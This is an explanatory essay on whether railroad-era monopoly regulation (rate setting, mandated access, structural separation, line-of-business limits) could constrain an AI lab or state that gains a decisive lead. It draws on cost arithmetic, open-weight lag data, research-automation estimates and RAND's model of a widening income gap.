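# Constraining a lab or state that pulls decisively ahead in AI: what monopoly regulation offers and where it fails

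## What is a decisive lead in AI, and how are monopolies normally regulated?

Monopoly regulation is the set of rules governments use to control railroads, telephone companies, power utilities and other firms whose customers have few alternatives. In the United States it began in the late nineteenth century and grew until the 1970s, when economists and officials turned against much of it and governments started to cut it back. The idea of applying it to artificial intelligence (AI) has recently become common. *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, opens with a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he foresees intelligence as a utility like electricity or water.

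Most such proposals deal with familiar commercial abuses like high prices and favouritism. It is harder to constrain a lab or state so far ahead that rivals and governments can no longer check it. Whether monopoly rules from the railroad age could do so depends on what kind of lead it has and what the rules need to work.

### What makes a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it ever does so.

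That is a very high bar. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, applied the definition to the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had been willing to use them without restraint. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest fraction of world output even if it rose ten-thousandfold.

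A *decisive economic advantage* is a related idea with a lower threshold. Tobias Sytsma of RAND, in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), defines it as a situation where the gap between leader and follower widens by itself until no policy the follower could adopt would restore the balance in time to matter. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's income. If the ratio falls to 1.5 within a few years, the leader had only a temporary lead, which economists call a first-mover advantage. The advantage is decisive if the ratio instead rises to 4 and keeps climbing, and the follower has no policy that would stop it.

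The two terms don't always apply together. Sytsma's model traces income gaps and leaves out military and geopolitical power, as a plain-language summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* acknowledges. A country could therefore be beyond economic challenge and still be unable to dominate anyone by force. But one advantage can also lead to the other. The research group Forethought, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers a country that reaches Bostrom's threshold through growth alone, without aggression or any breach of international norms. Rules that take effect only after an offence would be hard to apply to such a country.

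A lead in AI could grow or shrink over time. *Fast following*, which means reaching the leader's earlier level of capability soon afterwards and at much lower cost, closes the gap. *AI research automation*, the use of AI models to do the research that produces better AI models, could widen it.

As of December 2026, the race is close among AI models that outsiders can test. Several companies have a *frontier model*, which is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, three weeks after another Google model had taken first place on the same index. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. But Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far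 more powerful than their public ones. A lab can use such a model for its own coding and research. This is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Outsiders have little evidence of how close the race is among these unreleased models.

### Three situations that need different remedies

The leader may be a state, a lab that still answers to a government, or a lab that no longer does. The choice of remedy depends more on which of these it is than on the size of the lead.

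The ordinary tools of monopoly regulation apply to a firm that can charge more than competition would allow, or shut rivals out, but still obeys court orders. One of these tools is the antitrust lawsuit. But US antitrust law does not make monopoly itself illegal, as the economist Paul Joskow points out in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies* (2005), so a firm that got ahead through better technology or unusual skill may have broken no law. That is one reason legislatures also created regulators with power over prices and market entry.

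A firm stronger than its regulator poses a different problem, because no one can enforce even excellent rules against it. Milder versions of this have occurred with American utilities. Cities first regulated gas and electric companies through franchise contracts, which let the companies run pipes and wires through the streets. Joskow describes how cities lost control once large corporations served many towns from shared facilities, and how state commissions took over. Utility holding companies then built corporate pyramids that escaped state regulation too, according to Phenomenal World (2026), and federal regulation followed in 1935. Each time, a higher level of government stepped in, but if a company outgrew the national government, there might be no higher level to do so.

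Forethought considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". In the 2014 discussion, however, Christiano commented that an economically dominant firm would more probably have its assets confiscated by force than start taking everyone else's. Both could be right, because confiscation works while the state still has more force than the firm, so much depends on timing.

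No government sits above a state, so no commission can order a leading state to open its books. Other states have to rely on diplomacy, deterrence and trade policy, so proposals for constraining a state differ from those for regulating a company. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about a race driven by the belief that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. They base their answer on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and draw little on utility law.

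### Natural monopolies and essential facilities

The oldest economic argument for regulating a monopolist is that, in some markets, one supplier is cheaper than several. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can supply at lower cost than two or more firms could. Write C(q) for the total cost of producing a quantity q. The condition is then

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

for every way of dividing the output that customers want. Economists call costs with this property *subadditive*.

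The simplest case is a plant with a fixed cost of 100 and a constant cost of 1 per unit. One plant makes 100 units for 100 + 100 = 200. Two plants making 50 units each cost 150 each, or 300 in total. The second plant adds its fixed cost of 100 however the two divide the work.

| Total output | Cost with one plant | Cost with two plants | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 9% |
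| 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,200 | 1% |

The formula holds in every row, but in the last row a competitor adds so little cost that most people would gladly pay it. Subadditivity means that a single supplier is cheapest, but it doesn't settle whether the saving is worth living with a monopolist.

The same example also shows why leaving such a market alone causes problems. Competition tends to push the price down towards the cost of one more unit, which here is 1. At that price, the plant earns 100 from selling 100 units but has spent 200. A lone seller can charge far more than the average cost of 2, and has an incentive to do so. Regulators have traditionally aimed for a price equal to the average cost. American Affairs describes the calculation as one big division problem, in which the utility's costs are divided by the volume of service it sells. Here that is 200 divided by 100, or 2.

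A natural monopoly can end when demand grows, even if the technology stays the same. Joskow gives the example of a firm whose cost of producing q units is 1 + q², so each extra unit costs more than the last. At a total output of 1.2, one firm costs 2.44 and two equal firms cost 2.72, so a single firm is cheaper. At an output of 2, one firm costs 5 and two cost 4. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether the costs of frontier AI make a single supplier cheapest.

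An *essential facility* is a narrower idea: an input that a monopolist controls and that rivals need to compete but cannot reasonably duplicate. The concept requires two markets, as the OECD explains in *The Essential Facilities Concept* (1996). The monopolist controls the input in the upstream market and typically competes downstream with the firms that want to buy it. According to the American Bar Association, US courts have treated railway bridges into St. Louis, a sports stadium and a multi-day ski pass as essential. The tests vary by country. In the US, a rival must show that no alternative is feasible; inconvenience or some economic loss is not enough.

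### Which industries count as utilities

Natural monopoly explains only part of the historical list of regulated industries. The list includes railroads, pipelines, telephones and banks, and at times it has also included wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Sitaraman argues that lawmakers reasoned by analogy and never applied a mechanical test, and that the industries resemble one another without all sharing a single feature.

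Three features recur in that account. First, utilities tend to be inputs into other activities, as electricity is for the machines it runs. Second, they tend to sell services, which customers cannot trade among themselves as they could trade goods, and this gives the provider a kind of power over them. Third, something usually weakens competition, whether natural monopoly, a network effect (the service becomes more valuable as more people use it), high switching costs, or a need for firms to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

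Sitaraman also stresses that preventing abuse was only one aim. Governments wanted utilities to build infrastructure across a whole territory, keep it running and serve everyone, and they thought wide access supported democracy. This explains why companies have often welcomed such regulation.

On this view, a legislature may treat AI as a utility even if AI does not satisfy the subadditivity formula. Since the 1930s, American constitutional law has likewise allowed governments to regulate prices in businesses that are not natural monopolies. Courts had earlier limited price control to a small class of businesses, such as Chicago's grain elevators, which formed a virtual monopoly. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld a New York board that set milk prices, and governments have since regulated the prices of taxis, apartments and insurance, which Joskow notes are not plausible natural monopolies.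 Governments still may not take private property without just compensation, and regulated prices have to respect that.

### The four tools

*Mandated access* is a legal duty to let others, including rivals, use a facility on stated terms. It was a response to owners who refused such access. In electricity, for example, a company that owned the transmission lines and also sold power could keep competing generators out of the market by refusing to carry their electricity.

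*Rate regulation* is public control of the prices or profit of a firm that faces too little competition. It addresses the classic harm of monopoly, which is that the firm sells less and charges more than it would under competition. In 1885 Massachusetts gave a board the power to set maximum gas rates, and by 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had utility commissions.

*Structural separation* puts two stages of a business under different ownership or control. It is meant to prevent self-preferencing, where the owner of a bottleneck favours its own business over the customers who compete with it. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred American railroads from carrying the commodities of companies in which they held a stake, with one exception, because a railroad that also sold goods had an incentive to give other shippers worse service.

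A *line-of-business restriction* bars a firm from named markets so that it cannot use a monopoly in one market to win another. After the breakup of the Bell telephone system in the 1980s, the local operating companies faced restrictions in equipment manufacturing, information services and long-distance service. Marvel (1987) discusses each in *Organization and Competition in Telecommunications*.

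These tools partly depend on one another. A railroad that must accept all shippers can still get rid of one by quoting an absurd price, so access rules usually need some control of rates. Separation also leaves a gap, because an independent owner can still pick its customers or overcharge them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) treat separation as a limit on lines of business, but they still consider it easier to enforce than equal access. An inspector can see whether a company owns a forbidden business, while checking whether it treats a thousand customers equally takes constant monitoring, and the customers who could complain may be afraid to.

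### What this regulation presupposes

All four tools depend on conditions that gas and railroad regulators could mostly take for granted: the government can compel the firm, the firm sells a service to others, someone can measure its costs, and the technology changes slowly enough for hearings to keep up. Later sections cover whether these conditions hold for AI.

Monopoly regulation relies on compulsion, which is easy to overlook because American utilities came to accept it. A commission can require a company to publish its prices, open its books and seek approval for its investments. In 1910 the electricity magnate Samuel Insull wrote that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted". According to Phenomenal World, he wanted to stop cities from taking over the electricity companies. His consent depended on a believable threat, so a firm that no government could take over would have much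 less reason to accept regulation.

The tools of monopoly regulation also depend on a sale. Regulators set a rate by dividing cost by the volume of service sold, and an access claim begins when a rival asks to buy. If a lab keeps its best model for its own research, there is no volume to divide by and no price to publish, even if that model is worth more to the lab than everything it sells.

The regulator also has to know the firm's fixed cost, which is 100 in the example above. If the firm reports 150 and nobody can disprove it, the approved price rises from 2 to 2.50. The firm always knows its own costs better than the regulator, and Joskow presents the traditional procedures, such as accounting standards and inspection of records, as an attempt to narrow that disadvantage. Those procedures worked on pipes and rails, which an engineer could count.

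Slowness may be the greatest weakness of monopoly regulation. Congress created the federal railroad commission in 1887 and passed the Hepburn Act nineteen years later. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions for electric power in 1907, and the federal law on utility holding companies came twenty-eight years later. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI does not move too fast for this sort of law. They say that the products change quickly but the supply chain of chips, cloud computing and models is fairly stable, and that waiting gives the companies time to entrench themselves. Their argument is good if the worry is lasting commercial concentration, but less convincing for a lead that opens while the hearings are still going on. Sytsma warns that the time in which a follower can usefully act may be shorter than an ordinary policy cycle.

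## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A frontier model, like a railroad, costs a great deal to build but little to run for one more customer. This is the main economic reason for treating an AI lab as a utility. Most of the scholarship behind it dates from 2022 to 2024, before labs sold reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The most detailed reply, by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, appeared in 2026. They are right that nobody has a monopoly now, but their own numbers still satisfy the formal condition for a natural monopoly, and keeping close to the leader costs more than they suggest.

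### The case for

The law professor Tejas Narechania made the cost argument for natural monopoly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). A developer pays for training once and each query afterwards costs little, so the average cost of a query falls as use grows. Narechania limited the claim to applications with especially high development and computing costs and especially strong network effects. Narechania conceded that most software is cheap to write compared with building a power plant and a grid, so having a second supplier wastes less.

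The network effect comes from data. The first product on the market collects customer data before any rival can. If the developer uses that data to improve the product, it attracts more customers, who provide more data, and a small lead grows.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, extended the argument to foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. They added economies of scope, which exist when one company can make several products more cheaply than several companies can make one each, and the scarcity of data, computing power and skilled researchers. Writing when OpenAI was the clear leader, they expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable ones.

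In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown 3.1-fold a year for fifteen years. They argued that as this cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms, though growth in the market has the opposite effect.

The RAND paper *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024) uses five criteria: interchangeable products, economies of scale, sunk costs (money a firm cannot get back if it leaves), network effects and economies of scope. It counts data, research and the computing power for training as fixed costs, and treats the computing power for answering queries as a less significant variable cost. Frontier labs plainly have economies of scale and sunk costs, but it is harder to show that their products are interchangeable or that network effects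 are strong. Answering queries also now probably costs a large lab more than a training run does, so the paper's ranking of costs is outdated.

### Fixed cost against demand

Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* by arguing that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with what customers will pay. GPT-4 cost OpenAI roughly $100 million to train, and outsiders speculate that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. But ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, answering their queries costs perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. In a market of that size, a $1 billion training cost does not seem large enough to keep rivals out.

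The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the costs fail the test for natural monopoly. One supplier would spend 1 + 5 = $6 billion. Two suppliers who each train a model and split the same customers would spend 1 + 1 + 5 = $7 billion, about 17% more. Costs are therefore still subadditive, but the extra $1 billion is small enough to be worth spending if competition brings better or cheaper models. This is a good argument against a regulated monopoly, but it is weaker than the claim in the title.

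Goldstein and Salib also note that once a factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. This applies poorly to AI, because a lab that runs short of capacity can copy its model into another data centre without retraining it, while a new firm has to pay for both the data centre and a model.

The $1 billion is also a narrow count because it covers only the training of one model. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) put business spending on deploying AI at an annual rate of $177 billion. According to a Chinese news summary of the report, Yue (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, Menlo estimated spending on model development at $102.5 billion a year. That is 58 cents per dollar of deployment spending, compared with about 8 cents per dollar of revenue in Goldstein and Salib's example. Menlo is an investor in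 Anthropic. Its estimate also combines spending by many labs, so no single entrant has to spend that much. Still, the true ratio is probably well above 8 cents per dollar.

The trend supports Goldstein and Salib better. According to Yue's account of the Menlo figures, deployment spending was only $1.7 billion in 2023, so it grew about a hundredfold in three years. At 3.1-fold a year, training costs would have grown about thirtyfold over the same period. Demand has grown faster than fixed costs, although it started from almost nothing and can't keep up that pace for long.

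### The cost of following

The reply rests mainly on fast following, in which a rival matches the leader's earlier work cheaply. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why this is possible. First, better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability about every eight months, according to an estimate from researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field. Second, capability follows a power law, so computing power must grow by a much larger multiple than capability does. If performance rose with computing power to the power of 0.1, for example, doubling performance would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still reach 79% of the leader's performance.

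Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose V3 model far outperformed GPT-4 and was trained in late 2024 for just over $5 million. They describe this as a tenth of GPT-4's cost a year after its release. It was about a twentieth, and the gap was about 21 months, since Epoch AI dates GPT-4 to March 2023. If costs halved every eight months, they would have fallen to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek beat the trend. The $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat V3 for about $5 million.

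The second, more important trend is that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months, according to another Epoch AI estimate they cite in a footnote. If the leader's newest model costs $1 billion to train, its best model eight months ago cost $500 million, and better methods have since cut the cost of matching that older model to $250 million. In general, a follower L months behind pays the leader's current training cost multiplied by 2^(−L/4).

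| Follower's lag | Leader's original cost for that level | Follower's cost now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $707 million | $500 million |
| 6 months | $595 million | $354 million |
| 12 months | $354 million | $125 million |
| 24 months | $125 million | $16 million |

Staying two years behind the leader is therefore cheap, but staying six months behind costs about a third of what the leader pays. If the lag stays the same, every figure in the last column doubles every eight months. The calculation assumes that both trends continue and that followers learn every improvement in method. The second assumption is generous to followers.

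Goldstein and Salib compare AI to an imaginary railroad age in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that a latecomer could soon build a parallel line and compete on price. A closer comparison would have the first company also opening a faster and dearer line every few months. Follower models have indeed become large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

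### User data and differences between products

The older argument about user data is now much weaker. Labs once improved their models mainly by training them to predict more human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires good problems, reliable checks and virtual environments for practice, and ordinary conversations with customers supply little of that. Goldstein and Salib add that user data can even do harm, citing OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

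They allow one exception, for skills such as an electrician's. A model may have to learn these by watching real jobs and directing a person's hands, so a lab with many such users would have data that rivals lack. Opinions differ on whether ordinary text gives a similar advantage. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, warns that public text is running out and that large technology companies own valuable private collections. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, argues that developers can buy data or use what is openly available.

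Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the fixed cost, however, because engineers have to build the environments and training in them uses a lot of computing power. Scale may therefore be a bigger advantage for a lab that gains less from its users.

The last step in the reply is that the products differ. Some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another solves a mathematics problem that the first cannot. Customers may therefore keep paying several firms even if one is cheaper or better on average. Surveys from 2026 support this. According to Yue's account of the Menlo report, Anthropic received 55% of what businesses spent on calling language models from their own software, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. But Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported a different ranking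 when VentureBeat asked businesses in August which platform they mainly used to build AI agents. Of those that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic. Rankings would not usually differ this much in a market with a natural monopolist.

### The market in 2026

The lead in frontier AI changes hands often. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many tests, it changed four times in seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August 2025 with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November with 153.5. OpenAI retook the lead in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. The margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it may be more accurate to call this a long tie. By December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on a different index.

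That last result comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which also measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind on release, and the lag grows daily until a new open-weight model comes out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, so the lag has not clearly shrunk.

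Other measures give longer lags:

- Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average since January at four months, slightly wider than in October 2025.
- In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported.
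- A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for a test they have seen.

Goldstein and Salib's claim of roughly six months holds up well, then, though the private tests suggest that public scores flatter the followers.

They are right that prices have fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. They date the first price to January 2025, but Epoch AI lists o3's release as April 16, so the eightfold drop took less than four months.

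Spending has nevertheless become more concentrated. According to Yue, Menlo estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 69% of business spending on AI deployment, up from 50% a year earlier. Open-weight models' share of the tokens that American businesses used rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. Their share of spending was smaller than their share of tokens because open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed ones. Businesses still chose closed models for about four-fifths of their use, despite paying more than five times as much per token.

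In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Revenue that high fits poorly with the idea that a nearly equal model is nearly as good a substitute. Customers may be slow to switch, or the last few months of progress may be worth a great deal to them, in which case a small gap in test scores can support a large gap in revenue.

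AI companies' profits don't yet look like a grocery store's either. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which fierce competition holds four giant AI companies to margins of about 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Those commitments presumably run over years and pay partly for serving customers, so they are not all fixed cost. Even so, a newcomer to the frontier now has to commit far more than the $1 billion in the reply's example. OpenAI and Anthropic were startups when they overtook Google, but a frontier model was much cheaper then.

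### Short monopolies in a row

Goldstein and Salib accept that the newest model brings some monopoly power. Until followers catch up, its owner can charge high prices for tasks that no open-weight model can do. They consider this close to ideal because temporary profits reward innovation, as a patent does. This is partly why they oppose price controls and advise waiting.

The worry is that short monopolies can follow one another without a break. A follower that is always four months behind never sells the best model, so customers who need the best one buy from the same few firms every time, and the profits from each round help pay for the next round of training. None of the open-weight models that Raschka discusses matched the best closed models when it was released. Yue paraphrases Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, as saying that frontier models are so hard to build that the top labs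 have a huge advantage, but that no lead is permanent.

The top position in frontier AI has so far rotated among several companies, so "serial oligopoly" describes the market better than "natural monopoly". This is a fairly mild commercial problem. But when a lead could escape control, its length matters less than what the leader can do with it. A six-month lead in writing essays is harmless, but the same lead in finding flaws in other people's software might not be, especially if one lab were also ahead of rivals with closed models.

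### What the reply takes for granted

Every lag in these comparisons runs from the day a model became available to the public. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab used a model internally for six months before selling it, a follower that seemed to be three months behind would be nine months behind.

Withholding a model also makes it harder to copy. Some developers have trained open models on the outputs of closed ones, as Vipra and Korinek noted of Alpaca, an early example, but outsiders cannot do this with a model they cannot query. Price competition also stops mattering, since a lab that keeps its best model for its own research has no customers for a cheaper rival to take.

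The other assumption is that the leader and its followers both improve at a steady pace. Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue more or less indefinitely if power-law scaling holds and training methods keep improving. But the halving of costs was measured when ideas were spreading quickly through papers, open models and people changing jobs. A leader that kept its methods secret would slow that decline for everyone else. And if the leader's models sped up its research while rivals kept to their old pace, the lag would lengthen with each generation, even as the cost of reaching any past level of capability kept falling.

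## Could a temporary lead become permanent?

Economies of scale help explain why few companies sell frontier AI, but they don't widen the leader's lead. The lead grows only if being ahead helps the leader improve its AI faster than its rivals do. Automating AI research could do this directly, if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Revenue could do it more slowly, if the leader spends its AI income on chips that rivals cannot afford.

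### Three months at ten times the pace

Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, points out that the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Suppose one lab is three months ahead when its models make its research ten times faster. Those three months would then equal thirty months of progress at today's pace, at least as much as the whole field achieved between mid-2024 and the end of 2026.

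The follower needs three months to reach the point where the leader sped up. In that time the leader gains thirty months of progress and the follower gains three, so the gap grows from three months of progress to thirty. If the follower then gets the same tenfold boost, the gap stops growing. The follower is still only three months behind in calendar time, and it catches up quickly if progress later slows.

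Faster research alone therefore gives the leader a large advantage for a short time. The advantage lasts if the leader uses those months to secure something rivals can't get back, such as most of the world's chips, or if it keeps its methods secret, so that the follower never gets the same speedup. Cotra worries mostly about what could happen during those months. If no other AI could defend against the leader's, police forces and armies would have to rely on the leader's model for protection. A company that kept the model to itself might develop weapons that threatened even the US military, which is partly why Cotra would make labs sell any model they use internally.

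### How much of AI research is automated

Nobody has measured anything close to a tenfold speed-up. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a three-month lead is worth almost six months of progress at the earlier pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

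The estimate is shaky. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and other analyses of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74% as long and go about 1.35 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of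 the work. The calculation leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead, which may be why METR's figure is higher.

The work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled this for coding, although some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. In the strictest version of Kwa's argument, researchers who spend half their time on other essential work can at most double their output, even if coding takes them no time.

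Much of that other work is deciding what to try next, and AI is getting better at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that trend continues, judgement may not limit research for long, but experiments will still need chips. The Decoder reports that computing power limits the pace even in the fully automated scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

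All these figures are about the speed of AI research, mostly at one company. A runaway lead requires one lab to speed up while its rivals don't, and OpenAI and Google can use their own models for research too. The redactions in METR's report may reveal more about the gap between labs. METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, so Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals.

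### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage makes the conditions for a runaway lead explicit. It has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them: technology quality (x), deployment, meaning how widely the economy uses AI (z), hardware (h) and income (y). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity and 0.69 means a two-to-one lead. With a prime for the change per year, the main equations are

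x′ = φ + λ₁x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The first term in each line is a head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The "min" in the first line means a country learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The "max" in the second line slows deployment when it outpaces hardware.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
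| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

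Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. The income gap, y, is then 0.3 times the gap in ordinary capital plus 0.7 times (x + z). If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, this simplifies to y = x + z. Slow investment delays the widening of the gap but doesn't stop it.

The most important parameter is λ₁. At −0.14, copying closes half of the logarithmic gap in five years, so a 2-to-1 lead shrinks to 1.4 to 1. At +0.14, the logarithmic gap doubles every five years, so the same lead grows to 4 to 1 after five years, 16 to 1 after ten and 256 to 1 after fifteen. A positive λ₁ represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI keeps speeding up AI research.

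A lead can also grow when λ₁ is negative. When hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to wider use, and experience from that use improves the technology. This deployment loop outweighs copying if βρ > λ₁λ₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04, so β and ρ of 0.25 each are enough.

When hardware is scarce, the feedback loop works through reinvestment. Income buys chips, chips allow more deployment, and deployment improves the technology that earns the income. If investment adjusts quickly, the gap widens when βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, it widens when β exceeds 0.6. A chip shortage can therefore protect a rich leader, even though it slows the leader down.

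Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values at random from the ranges and following each run for twenty simulated years. About 21% of the runs fell into a regime where the gap closes, and the rest into one where it widens. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Research that speeds itself up (a positive λ₁) was present in 96% of these extreme cases. Of the extreme cases without it, the reinvestment loop produced 80 and the deployment loop only 2. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

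These shares depend on the range chosen for λ₁, so they shouldn't be read as odds. A positive λ₁ always makes the gap widen in this model, and five-eighths of the range is positive, so about 62% of runs were bound to diverge. The top of the range is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts with software progress of 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms and supposes that automation makes it four times as fast for the leader alone. If half of that progress matters and a quarter of the speed-up survives copying, the result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53. But 0.53 is the amount the gap would grow each year, while the equation multiplies λ₁ by the existing gap. The equation therefore makes the lead grow faster as it widens, although a one-off speed-up would add the same amount to it each year.

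A run can also count as diverging when the gap is small. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 30% richer after twenty years.

### What the follower can do

The model is more useful for comparing causes. Sytsma tests a policy called full-stack denial, in which the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. If the follower starts when the leader's income is five times its own, the strongest version prevents a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier raises the 12% to about 25%. A milder policy, which limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, prevents the gap in 19% of the extreme runs without an intelligence explosion and 1% of those with one.

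Early action works better because the gap is smaller and has had less time to compound. A weak policy adopted at a twofold income gap can be more effective than a strong one adopted at a fivefold gap. According to Sytsma's summary, the median run with an intelligence explosion reaches a hundredfold gap in about 10 years, compared with 14.5 years for the slower loops. However, part of the contrast between causes comes from the size of the policies. Even the strongest version of denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so a value of 0.3 remains well above zero. A follower that could steal the leader's best models might do much better.

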